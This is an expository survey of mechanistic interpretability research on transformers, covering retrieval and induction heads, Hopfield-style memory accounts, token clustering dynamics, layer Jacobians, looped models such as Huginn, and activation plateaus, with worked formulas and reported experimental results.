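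Their evidence covers 34 transformers and more than 50,000 experiments in which they switched off a single head. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as the text gets longer. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later removed all induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On artificial token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

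### How to find a retrieval head

A retrieval head copies relevant tokens from earlier text into the output, often from thousands of tokens away. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the term and a way to detect such heads:

1. Hide a sentence, the "needle", in a long and unrelated text, and ask a question that only this sentence answers.
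2. Let the model answer, always taking its most probable token.
3. For each token it generates, find the input token to which the head gives the most attention. If that token lies in the needle and is the same as the generated one, count it as copied.
4. Divide the number of needle tokens the head copied by the number of tokens in the needle.
5. Average over about 600 tests, which combine three sets of needles and texts, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions for the needle.

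For example, a model is given the needle "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" and reproduces all six words, each of which we treat as one token. When the model writes "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", one head attends most to the matching word in the needle. For the other three words, it attends most to the first token of the text. The head's score is 3/6, or 0.5. If it scores 0.25 and 0 in two further tests, its average is 0.25. Wu and colleagues count every head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head, so this one qualifies.

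The score depends only on which token gets the most attention, so a head that gives 40% of its attention to the right word and 41% to the first token of the text gets no credit for that word. The score also can't fully separate retrieval from induction. Once the model has written "Dolores", an induction head will attend to the word that followed "Dolores" in the needle, and the procedure counts this as a copy.

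### What happens without them

In models from four families, between 3% and 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. Wu and colleagues then masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, which removed their output. Every model then scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking random heads did much less damage. As more high-scoring heads were masked, the models first left out parts of the needle, then made up fluent but false answers. On questions about recent news articles, masking these heads lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy score by up to 23%. It also hurt reasoning written out step by step, but hardly changed direct answers from the model's stored knowledge.

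Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the experiment on newer models with a simpler detector. Masking the 87 heads it found in OLMo-2-7B lowered recall of a random five-character code from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. Rotary position encoding rotates some query and key dimensions quickly as the distance between two tokens grows, and others slowly. When Bayram zeroed the 32 slowest of the 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads, recall fell to 0.18, but zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 0.98. The heads therefore depend on the part of the query-key match that changes least with distance, which is what a lookup across a long text would need.

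Which heads count as retrieval heads depends a good deal on the detector. When Bayram compared two detectors on Qwen2.5-7B, the heads on both lists made up only 22% of all the heads on either. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that a head must copy anything. They score a head by how much attention the words of a question give to the passages that contain the evidence:

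$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\;\sum_{u \in D^*} A_h^{t\to u}$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens, $D^*$ the set of evidence tokens, and $A_h^{t\to u}$ the attention weight of head $h$ from $t$ to $u$. Zhang and colleagues used 70 realistic questions about long chat histories to rank the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. Only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Masking their top 32 made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 by the copying score did much less harm, even though Wu and colleagues had used the needle test to find those heads.

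These heads can also be used for search. Zhang and colleagues ranked the passages of a long chat history by the attention they received from 16 such heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The top ten passages contained 92% of the relevant ones, compared with 85% using all heads and 79% using the better of two dedicated search models. On a standard set of search tasks, however, the 70-billion-parameter Llama did slightly better when it was prompted to rank the passages directly.

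### The active heads change from token to token

Both scores are averages over many tests. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, instead recorded which heads were copying at each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a typical step, but 238 were active at least once. The overlap between consecutive steps (heads active at both, divided by heads active at either) averaged 0.28, which is about six shared heads when 13 are active at each step.

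They then masked the active heads at every step. This hurt the needle test far more than masking an equal number of heads with the best average scores. Part of the difference comes from the procedure, which first runs the model normally to see which heads attend to the right token and then masks exactly those heads. The more informative result is that other heads did not make up for the loss. As more active heads were masked, between 4.5 and 7 of the 20 heads with the best average scores became active in their place, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0 by the time 20 were masked.

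Lin and colleagues also trained a small network to predict, from the model's last-layer vector, which heads matter at each step. They used the five heads it ranked highest to select evidence for questions that require combining several facts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.56 with this method, compared with 0.51 using a fixed set of five heads. Three other models gained less than 0.02, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.54 to 0.50. Tracking the active heads at each step describes the model more accurately than using a fixed set, but its practical advantage so far is small.

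### Training and decoding with retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to create training data. They generated two responses to each prompt, one from the normal model and one from a copy with its retrieval heads masked, and trained the model to prefer the first. On HELMET, a benchmark for long texts, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. Because masking any heads makes a response worse, they also trained the model against a copy with other heads masked. This gave 47.2, so about two thirds of the gain depended on choosing retrieval heads. In Qwen3-8B, the score rose from 44.7 to 45.6 with retrieval heads masked, but masking random heads did slightly better, at 45.9. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3's retrieval being spread over more heads.

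Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, changed attention during generation without changing the model's weights. They first asked Qwen3-8B to trace a path through a list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. Even then, the query-focused heads usually ranked the correct link among the top 5%, but the share of attention it received had fallen.

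Softmax explains how a token can keep its rank and lose its share. If the right token's score is higher than each of its $N-1$ rivals' by $\delta$, its attention weight is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-\delta}}$$

With $\delta = 10$, the right token's weight is 0.85 among 4,000 tokens but only 0.41 among 32,000, though it is still the highest weight in both cases. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a second failure. As the number of candidates grows, the best score among the wrong tokens tends to rise, until one of them scores higher than the right token. A lower softmax temperature helps against dilution but makes this second failure worse.

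DySCO, the method of Ye and colleagues, therefore raises only selected tokens. At each step it averages the attention of the retrieval heads, selects the tokens that together receive about 95% of it, and adds $\log\beta$ to their scores in every head of the model, where $\beta$ is a number above 1. This multiplies their odds by $\beta$. In the example with 32,000 tokens, $\beta = 4$ would raise the right token's weight from 0.41 to 0.73. Ye and colleagues compared it with versions that used random heads, or that chose the tokens once and kept them:

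| Qwen3-8B | Path tracing, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Multiple choice on long texts, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| Tokens chosen by random heads | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| Tokens chosen once | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |
| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |

Sharpening all attention equally scored 25 on path tracing. On the other two tasks, using random heads gave nearly half of DySCO's gain, so some of the benefit there does not depend on finding the right heads. The extra pass increases computation per generated token by about 60%. When a long input is followed by a much shorter output, total computation rises by only about 4% to 6%, because reading the input takes most of the computation.

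### Lookup without an attractor

It is reasonable to call retrieval heads associative memory because they recall something from a cue. But they recall one item from another in a single step, and feeding the result back doesn't make the process settle. Given "Maria", an induction head returns "Keller", and given "Keller", it returns whatever came after "Keller". Repeating the lookup recites the text, whereas a Hopfield network that has reached a stored pattern stays there. The turnover of active heads in Lin and colleagues' experiment fits recitation better than settling. The main exception may be a text that has begun to repeat itself, since induction heads would then favour repeating the same phrase again.

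(The term has another common use. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) notes that theorists increasingly treat a weight matrix as an associative memory. That memory is learned in training and lasts, while the one a retrieval head searches consists of the current text.)

Only the Hopfield account's theory of a single step remains. Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one update is enough to retrieve a stored pattern when the patterns are well separated. Applied to retrieval heads, this theory predicts that recall is better when attention is sharp, that similar keys interfere with each other, and that longer keys leave room for more distinguishable items. These predictions also follow from softmax and dot products without any energy function, so confirming them doesn't favour the Hopfield account over a plain description of attention.

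*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a letter matched an earlier one. Flattening the attention of the three most important heads hurt performance, but sharpening it barely helped. In most cases where the model missed a match, attention was already on the right letter. Removing traces of the other letters, which many heads in many layers had written, helped more and lowered the false-alarm rate from 0.2–0.3 to about 0.1. This interference builds up outside the head, so a theory of competition between keys inside one head doesn't cover it.

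*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) also identifies heads in GPT-2 XL through which irrelevant text lowers the model's support for the right answer. Restricting these heads' access to that text reduced the interference and kept most of the benefit of helpful text.

The clearest measurements of interference from similar keys come from a test adapted from psychology, where it measures how old information disrupts people's recall of new information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest value of each. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Accuracy fell with more updates even when the total length of the text was held constant. The wrong answers were mostly older values from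 the same category.

We would expect a Hopfield memory to make errors of this kind, since entries in one category share most of their key. The theory doesn't predict the shape of the curve, though, or any effect of order, since its stored patterns have no order. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence instead of mixing the categories, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold and then collapsed. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) also found that, in 39 models, earlier entries disrupted recall of later ones much more than the reverse. To explain these effects of order, the theory would need an account of position, which a transformer gets from its position encoding and causal mask.

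The prediction about key length has better support. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models from scratch, dividing the same attention budget into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. At 3 billion parameters, widening the heads from 128 to 512 dimensions raised the score on a retrieval benchmark from 35.9 to 50.9, although they trained only one model of each kind. In smaller models, they widened the keys and queries separately from the values. Wide keys and queries with narrow values scored 37.8, while the reverse scored 31.3, about the same as when all three were narrow. This is consistent with a limit on how many keys a head can tell apart. But most of the advantage of wide heads remained when they froze the attention matrices during training on long texts, and heads of 256 and 512 dimensions spread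 their attention about equally. They think wide heads help mainly by letting the embeddings and feed-forward layers adapt better, which a capacity formula for one head wouldn't capture.

### Context as a gate on memory

The same question can call for different answers depending on what comes before it. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, extend the modern Hopfield network to allow for this. Each stored memory gets a gate, and the context opens some gates more than others before the query has settled on a memory. If $\zeta^{\mu}$ is a memory, $s_\mu$ the value of its gate and $q$ the query, the score of the memory is

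$$r_\mu = \zeta^{\mu}\cdot q + \lambda s_\mu$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the context. Their theorem gives a condition under which the network retrieves the target $\mu$ with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ and stays there:

$$\underbrace{\zeta^{\mu}\cdot q - \max_{\nu\neq\mu}\zeta^{\nu}\cdot q}_{\text{gap from the query}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\left(s_\mu - \max_{\nu\neq\mu}s_\nu\right)}_{\text{gap from the gates}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{(1-\epsilon)(N-1)}{\epsilon}$$

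With 1,000 memories, $\beta = 1$ and a required probability of 0.9, the right-hand side is 9.1. A query that favours the target by 5 falls short of this. If the context also favours the target by 2, any $\lambda$ above about 2.05 makes up the difference. If the context favours a rival instead, a larger $\lambda$ makes retrieval harder. The threshold comes from solving the softmax dilution formula for the gap, so only the gate term is new.

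In the full theory, gates of similar memories suppress each other with strength $\alpha$, and above a critical $\alpha$ the system selects a single memory. The retrieved memory also feeds back into the gates. Choraria and colleagues prove that if this feedback is weak enough, the system has exactly one fixed point for a given query and context, but they don't prove that it reaches this point from every starting state.

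To test the idea on Llama-3-8B, they used the rows of the unembedding matrix as memories, one per vocabulary token. The query was the model's activation for a question without examples. To represent the context, they subtracted this activation from the one the model produced when solved examples came first, and averaged the difference over many questions. They then added $\lambda$ times this average to the query and scored every token. The best result from a search over layers and values of $\lambda$ was about 86% accuracy at judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, compared with about 95% when the model saw the examples themselves.

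The test leaves out most of what is specific to the theory. It sets $\alpha$ to zero, because the unembedding matrix leaves almost no stable range for it, and it drops the feedback, because a single transformer layer has no loop. It uses the context vector without the learned projection that the theory allows, and it covers only one-token answers. This leaves $\zeta^{\mu}\cdot(q + \lambda c)$, where $c$ is the averaged context vector. This is ordinary steering, in which a vector is added to an activation and the logits are read off.

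A sum also cannot show that the context acts before the query, because the order of the two terms makes no difference. For evidence of that order, Choraria and colleagues rely on decoding the activations layer by layer. With examples, the likely tokens narrowed to the possible labels in the later layers, while without examples many tokens remained likely. But any model that has learned the task from its examples must end up with its probability on the labels, whether or not it works like a gated memory.

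## Do token representations settle as they pass through the layers?

A retrieval head takes only one step, but the residual stream passes through many layers, and each one averages information across tokens again. Repeated averaging tends to make token representations more alike. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect in a model simple enough to prove theorems about, in which all tokens eventually converge to the same point.

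### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Most transformers rescale a token's vector to a standard length before a layer reads it, so its direction matters more than its length. The model therefore puts every token on a sphere of radius 1. It treats depth as continuous time and sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity, which makes a token's query, key and value all equal to the token itself. Each of the $n$ tokens then moves according to

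$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}\, x_j\right)$$

Here $\dot{x}_i$ is the velocity of token $i$ and $Z_i$ is the sum of the exponentials, so the part in brackets is ordinary softmax attention. The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the component along $x_i$, which keeps the token on the sphere. As before, $\beta$ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. Every token moves and pulls on all the others, unlike in a modern Hopfield network, where one state moves and the stored patterns stay fixed.

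The system has an energy function:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,\,j}\exp(\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j)$$

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself, and the energy is lowest when all tokens coincide. (Geshkovski and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so their energy rises.) The proof that the energy defined here never rises also covers other weights, as long as the matrix $Q^{T}K$, built from the query and key matrices, is symmetric and equal to the value matrix. If the value matrix is minus the identity, the tokens repel each other and this energy rises.

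In the main theorem, which Geshkovski and colleagues credit to earlier work, almost every starting arrangement of tokens in three or more dimensions converges to a single point, for any number of tokens and any $\beta$. The exceptions, such as two tokens exactly opposite each other, have probability zero under a random start. The theorem assumes identity matrices in every layer, a single head without a causal mask, no feed-forward layers and unlimited time.

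Some of these assumptions can be relaxed when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens and the tokens start at random positions. The tokens then converge exponentially fast, and the query and key matrices can be arbitrary as long as they don't change with depth and the value matrix is still the identity. So few random points almost surely lie in one hemisphere, and all the other tokens pull the one closest to the hemisphere's edge inwards, so it can only move that way.

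A language model could not use a text whose tokens all had the same vector, so it matters how far the tokens in a real transformer converge by the last layer.

### Why clusters can last

With only two tokens, the whole arrangement comes down to their cosine similarity $c$. Token 1 gives token 2 the attention weight $e^{\beta c}/(e^{\beta}+e^{\beta c})$, and its movement along the sphere raises the cosine at a rate of this weight times $1-c^2$. Token 2 moves in the same way, which doubles the rate:

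$$\dot{c} = \frac{2(1-c^2)\,e^{\beta c}}{e^{\beta}+e^{\beta c}}$$

| Cosine $c$ | Rate at $\beta = 1$ | Rate at $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

At $\beta = 1$, two tokens at right angles approach each other quickly. At $\beta = 10$, they hardly move, because each gives nearly all its attention to itself. Two tokens that start at $c = 0.9$ move over a thousand times faster than the right-angle pair at this $\beta$.

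Going from $c = 0$ to $c = 0.9$ takes about 1.9 units of time at $\beta = 1$ and about 1,130 at $\beta = 10$. Of those 1,130 units, only about 12 come after the pair reaches $c = 0.5$. If each layer adds attention's output at full strength, one unit of time corresponds to one layer. The pair would then need more than a thousand layers at $\beta = 10$, whereas the largest GPT-2 has 48.

When there are many tokens and $\beta$ is high, tokens that start close together quickly merge into clusters. These clusters are metastable in the ordinary sense, because they are far apart and pull on each other so weakly that they seem to stand still, although they would eventually merge. In simulations on a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues saw two such clusters at $\beta = 4$ and three at $\beta = 9$. Which tokens cluster together depends on where they started, so these intermediate states keep some information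 about the text that the final state mostly loses.

Geshkovski and colleagues left a proof of metastability as an open problem. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024) proved it in *Emergence of Meta-Stable Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* for a large number $N$ of tokens that start at random positions all over the sphere. If the tokens were spread perfectly evenly, their pulls on one another would cancel. Random positions leave small irregularities, which attention amplifies, and one regular pattern grows faster than the rest. On a circle, the number of times this pattern repeats grows like $\sqrt{\beta}$, and in simulations the tokens gather into that many clusters.

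The proof shows that the pattern persists for times of order $\ln N$, which only doubles when the number of tokens $N$ grows from a thousand to a million. The proof also replaces the softmax denominator with $N$ and assumes that the tokens start without structure. The embeddings of real text do have structure, since related words already have similar vectors.

### What feed-forward layers change

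Attention in this model can only pull tokens together. A feed-forward layer works on each token separately, so it can push two neighbouring tokens in different directions.

Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, added a feed-forward layer to the energy. The layer's update is the gradient of an energy only if each hidden unit writes along the same direction it reads from. Under this condition, when the tokens stop moving, they typically sit at a finite number of separate points. This is surprising when tokens repel each other, because attention alone would then allow them to spread evenly over the sphere.

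In the repelling case, they also show that a stable state can't be a single tight cluster. On a circle at high $\beta$, no group of points within a distance of $1/(2\sqrt{\beta})$ can hold more than about 57% of the tokens. In the attracting case, the lowest-energy state is still one cluster, but the feed-forward weights alone determine where it lies, so its position would carry no information about the text. These results concern where the motion can stop, not how long the tokens take to get there.

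Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, split each feed-forward output in trained models into a part along the token's current vector, which changes only its length, and a part at right angles to it, which turns it. When they kept only the part that turns the vector, the models' predictions stayed close to normal. Keeping only the part that changes its length did about as much damage as removing the feed-forward output entirely.

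They also compared the direction in which attention alone would turn a token with the direction in which the whole block turned it. The cosine between the two averaged 0.59 in GPT-2 and 0.37 in Llama-3-8B. Since the block's update is the sum of its attention and feed-forward outputs, the feed-forward layer accounts for the difference. An attention-only theory therefore misses much of how tokens change direction, and these figures suggest it misses more in the larger model.

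Mudarisov and colleagues tested whether the tokens were drawing together by computing 1 minus the squared length of their average direction, which is 0 when all directions agree. This number often fell after attention and rose again after the feed-forward layer, so attention often drew the tokens together and the feed-forward layer spread them apart again. The critical directions near the tokens were more often saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others, than attractors. The feed-forward layers therefore usually spread the tokens without creating many separate attractors.

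### The search for clusters in trained models

ALBERT, a relative of BERT, uses the same weights in every layer, so it is closer to the particle model than most transformers are. Geshkovski and colleagues ran one Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT's extra-large version and found that the number of token pairs with a cosine similarity near 1 grew with depth.

*Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a blog post, describes a broader search in ALBERT, BERT and four sizes of GPT-2, with prompts that ranged from English and French prose to computer code. One of its measures is the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9:

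| Model | Depth | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 layers | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| GPT-2 large and XL | 36 and 48 layers | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| GPT-2 large, untrained | 36 layers | about 0.75 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 layers (its normal depth) | about 0 |
| ALBERT-base | up to 48 repeats | about 1 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 48 repeats | below 0.30 |
| ALBERT-base, untrained | about 3 layers | 1 |

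The ALBERT rows fit the idea that a finite stack stops early, since ALBERT-base collapses only when its layer runs far more times than it did in training. The untrained networks show that clustering doesn't have to be learned. Untrained ALBERT spreads its attention almost evenly, which is close to plain averaging, and collapses almost at once. In these two comparisons, training slowed the collapse.

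The evidence for long-lived clusters is weaker. The search counted any two sufficiently similar tokens as a cluster. In ALBERT-base, run for 48 repeats on a Wikipedia paragraph, it found 287 clusters that lasted about five repeats on average, although the longest lasted about 27. The post gives no figure for how long clusters last relative to how long they take to form, because its method counts a fully collapsed model as one very long plateau. High cosine similarity doesn't prove attraction, since all tokens may share one large component.

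Another result turned out to come from the causal mask. In GPT-2, attention seemed to divide the tokens into separate groups in every head. Untrained GPT-2 large gave the same result, so the measurement was not evidence of anything the model had learned. In ALBERT, which has no causal mask, only the trained model had heads that divided tokens in this way.

Measuring the energy was the most direct test of the theory. In every trained model and for every prompt, the energy moved in the wrong direction by more than 0.1% at one or more layers, although its overall change from first to last layer agreed with the theory. The post calls this a falsification, but the proof covers only special weights that trained models don't have, so the result shows that the proof's assumptions fail in practice. The post also cites a theorem against the finding that ALBERT-xlarge, which has more dimensions than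 ALBERT-base, collapses more slowly, but that theorem doesn't cover speed.

### How layers treat small differences

Whether a process settles depends on what it does to small differences. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that maps a small change in the residual stream before the layer to the resulting change after it. When the same rule is applied repeatedly, small changes around a fixed point die out if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has a magnitude below 1. Complex eigenvalues mean that the rule also rotates these changes.

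In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text samples. In all three models, about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian were complex. If a layer took a plain gradient step on an energy function, its Jacobian would be symmetric and all its eigenvalues would be real, so these layers are not taking such steps. The 98% figure is less informative about the effects of training, because a matrix of this size filled with independent random numbers would have about 99% complex eigenvalues.

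They also found eigenvalues with a magnitude above 1 at every depth. In the middle layers of Llama, these made up between 17% and 30% of the total. But because each layer has its own weights, the eigenvalues of a single layer don't tell us what happens over the whole stack. Even one matrix can mislead:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 3 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of the matrix [[0.5, 3], [0, 0.5]] are 0.5, so repeated multiplication eventually shrinks every vector. But the first multiplication turns (0, 1) into (3, 0.5), which is about three times as long. Non-normal matrices, whose eigenvectors aren't at right angles, can cause this kind of temporary growth. In a process that lasts only a few dozen steps, the growth may matter more than the eventual shrinking.

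Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all layers together and measured the effective rank of the product, which is roughly the number of directions in which a change to the first layer's input still affects the last layer's output. In Llama it was 6.7, out of 4,096 dimensions. In OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after, so the model learned this bottleneck. When they kept the eigenvalues of every layer in Llama but removed the non-normal part, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

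The bottleneck means that most small changes to the input affect the final layer in much the same few ways. This looks like convergence, but it doesn't show that the model returns to where it was. Effective rank only compares directions with each other, so it would be just as low if all changes grew and a few grew much faster than the rest.

### Models that repeat one block

A looped transformer applies the same rule repeatedly by rerunning one block of layers. The best-known example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two ordinary layers read the text, a block of four layers repeats, and two more layers produce the output. The repeated block starts from random numbers and receives the processed text on every loop, and researchers call this repeated input "input injection".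 *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that Huginn's results on reasoning benchmarks improve with up to 50 loops.

Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn is path-independent, meaning that different random starting states lead to the same result, and that the speed of convergence depends on the text. Huginn therefore passes the tests for a repeating rule and for convergence. Path independence also means that each text has only one basin, so there is no boundary to cross. The text determines the end state by changing the rule itself, whereas in a Hopfield network the starting state determines which of several memories the network reaches.

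In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops on maths word problems. Huginn, Parcae (a small model) and a version of Llama converted to loops all settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

A looped block can settle even though the vector keeps changing inside it. If a block applies layer $B_1$ and then layer $B_2$, and leaves a state $x$ unchanged, then $B_2(B_1(x)) = x$. The state between the layers is $y = B_1(x)$. Applying $B_1$ to both sides of the first equation gives $B_1(B_2(y)) = y$, so $y$ also recurs on every loop. It can be far from $x$, and the state then cycles between the two forever, with a separate fixed point after each layer.

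Input injection helps to explain why some models settle. For models that don't normalise the residual stream between layers, Blayney and colleagues write one loop as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e)$$

where $e$ is the processed text, $A$ sets how much of the old state carries over, and $R$ contains everything nonlinear. Without $R$, the state settles only if the spectral radius of $A$ (the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues) is below 1. Without input injection, $A$ is the identity and its spectral radius is exactly 1, so differences between two starting states never fade. In the converted Llama it is 0.48. If $A$ simply multiplied every vector by 0.48, ten loops would reduce a difference to less than 0.1% of its original size.

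A direct test of this used several versions of a Parcae model with 140 million parameters, each trained with at most 16 loops and with a single number in place of $A$. When the number was 0.25, the model's predictions stayed equally good far beyond 16 loops. When it was 1, the residual stream kept growing and predictions got worse. Ouro, which has no input injection, also gets worse when it runs for more loops than in training, whereas Huginn stays the same or improves.

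### Orbits and drifts

Not every token in Huginn settles. Geiping and colleagues also observed orbits, in which a token's state keeps circling, and sliders, in which it drifts steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues counted how often this happens on the same kind of maths problems:

| Text before the problem | Huginn tokens that did not reach a fixed point |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02% |
| A long description of a thoughtful assistant | 0.14% |
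| The same length of padding tokens | 0.05% |

Geiping and colleagues used the long description for their plots of orbits. The exact percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by eye, but orbits and drifts remained rare whichever thresholds they chose.

An orbit may just be a slowly fading oscillation that continues after the model has finished the useful work. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that orbits and drifts are especially common on tokens that need more computation, which could mean that the model is still working on the problem. But it also points out that looped models with the same design, training objective and performance can differ in whether they settle or keep moving, which suggests that the motion isn't necessary for the task. Researchers could test this by damping the oscillation and checking whether the answers get worse.

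### What interpretability researchers can do with this

For ordinary transformers, the most usable result is a test of whether the order of attention and feed-forward layers matters. Mudarisov and colleagues measured how much each feed-forward output changes when the layer reads the residual stream from before attention instead of after it. Where the change is small, attention and feed-forward can run in parallel. In GPT-2 large, running them in parallel in the 18 least sensitive layers raised the prediction error by 0.02, while doing so in four of the most sensitive layers raised it by 0.29. The estimated speed-up for the 18 layers was 1.24-fold. Choosing layers by this score also worked better than choosing them at random, but the score measures sensitivity directly and doesn't depend on there being any attractors.

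Blayney and colleagues prove that when the residual stream in a looped model stops changing from one loop to the next, each layer's attention pattern stops changing too. After that point, an analysis of a head in one loop holds for all later loops, so researchers don't have to repeat it. This doesn't apply to Ouro, whose attention patterns look similar over the first eight loops but drift later.

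Convergence can also serve as a stopping rule. *Looped Actor* (2026) describes a model that repeats its block until the state is stable, so the number of loops depends on the input. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a stable fixed point as a sign that reasoning is complete. This is a stronger claim, because the state can be just as stable when the answer is wrong.

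Researchers can check what the loops contribute by training simple classifiers on the activations. Blayney and colleagues did this with Huginn, using the classifiers to answer multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy rose sharply over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off. Such a curve shows when useful information stops accumulating, which the distance to a fixed point can't. Researchers can also test whether extra loops damage a model by running them and measuring its predictions. The spectral radius is most useful before training, when that test isn't possible yet.

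These methods apply to few of the models in use today. According to *Solve the Loop* (2026), looped models are difficult to train, and training one can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size. Blayney and colleagues warn that a model that reasons in loops instead of in text leaves no written reasoning to inspect. If such models become common, interpretability researchers will therefore need tools for reading their internal states.

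## Activation plateaus: regions where small changes have little effect

Although ordinary transformers don't repeat a block as looped ones do, researchers can still push an activation at one layer and see whether later layers undo the push. In many models, the output hardly changes until the push reaches a certain size, and then it changes abruptly. Researchers call the flat region around an activation an activation plateau or a stable region.

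### Mixing two activations

The basic experiment needs two prompts. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run both prompts and record the last token's activation after the first layer. Call the two activations $A$ and $B$.
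2. Run the first prompt again, but replace $A$ with the mixture $A + \alpha(B - A)$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and measure how far the last layer's activation has moved from its normal value.

If $F$ stands for everything the model computes after the first layer, the distance is

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert$$

Janiak and colleagues computed $d(\alpha)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ and divided each result by $d(1)$, so every curve runs from 0 to 1. If a model passed changes on in proportion, the curve would be a straight line. For the pair above, the curve in Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from 2024, stayed flat, rose sharply, then flattened again.

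Two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line instead. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in the same region. That is weak evidence, because untrained models also give nearly straight lines. Dividing by $d(1)$ also hides how much the output changed in total.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already found plateaus in GPT-2 small. They rotated an activation in a random direction, keeping its length, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. With activations from real text, the probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. With artificial activations that had the same mean and covariance as real ones, the probabilities changed immediately. The plateaus therefore surround activations that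 text produces, rather than filling the whole space.

They also reported that an activation left the plateau sooner when pushed towards another real activation than when pushed in a random direction. Heimersheim later added a note doubting this result, because the choice of random directions may explain much of the difference. The post also warned that there might be trivial explanations, such as models behaving oddly on activations unlike any that occurred in training.

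Janiak and colleagues extended the work to OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. They also coloured two-dimensional slices of activation space by the output each point produced. The colours blended smoothly in an untrained OLMo-7B, then separated into patches with sharp borders during training. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma didn't.

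Activation plateaus are much larger than the cells in which a network behaves almost linearly. On the way from one prompt to another, the output usually jumped only once, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last feed-forward layer switched sign.

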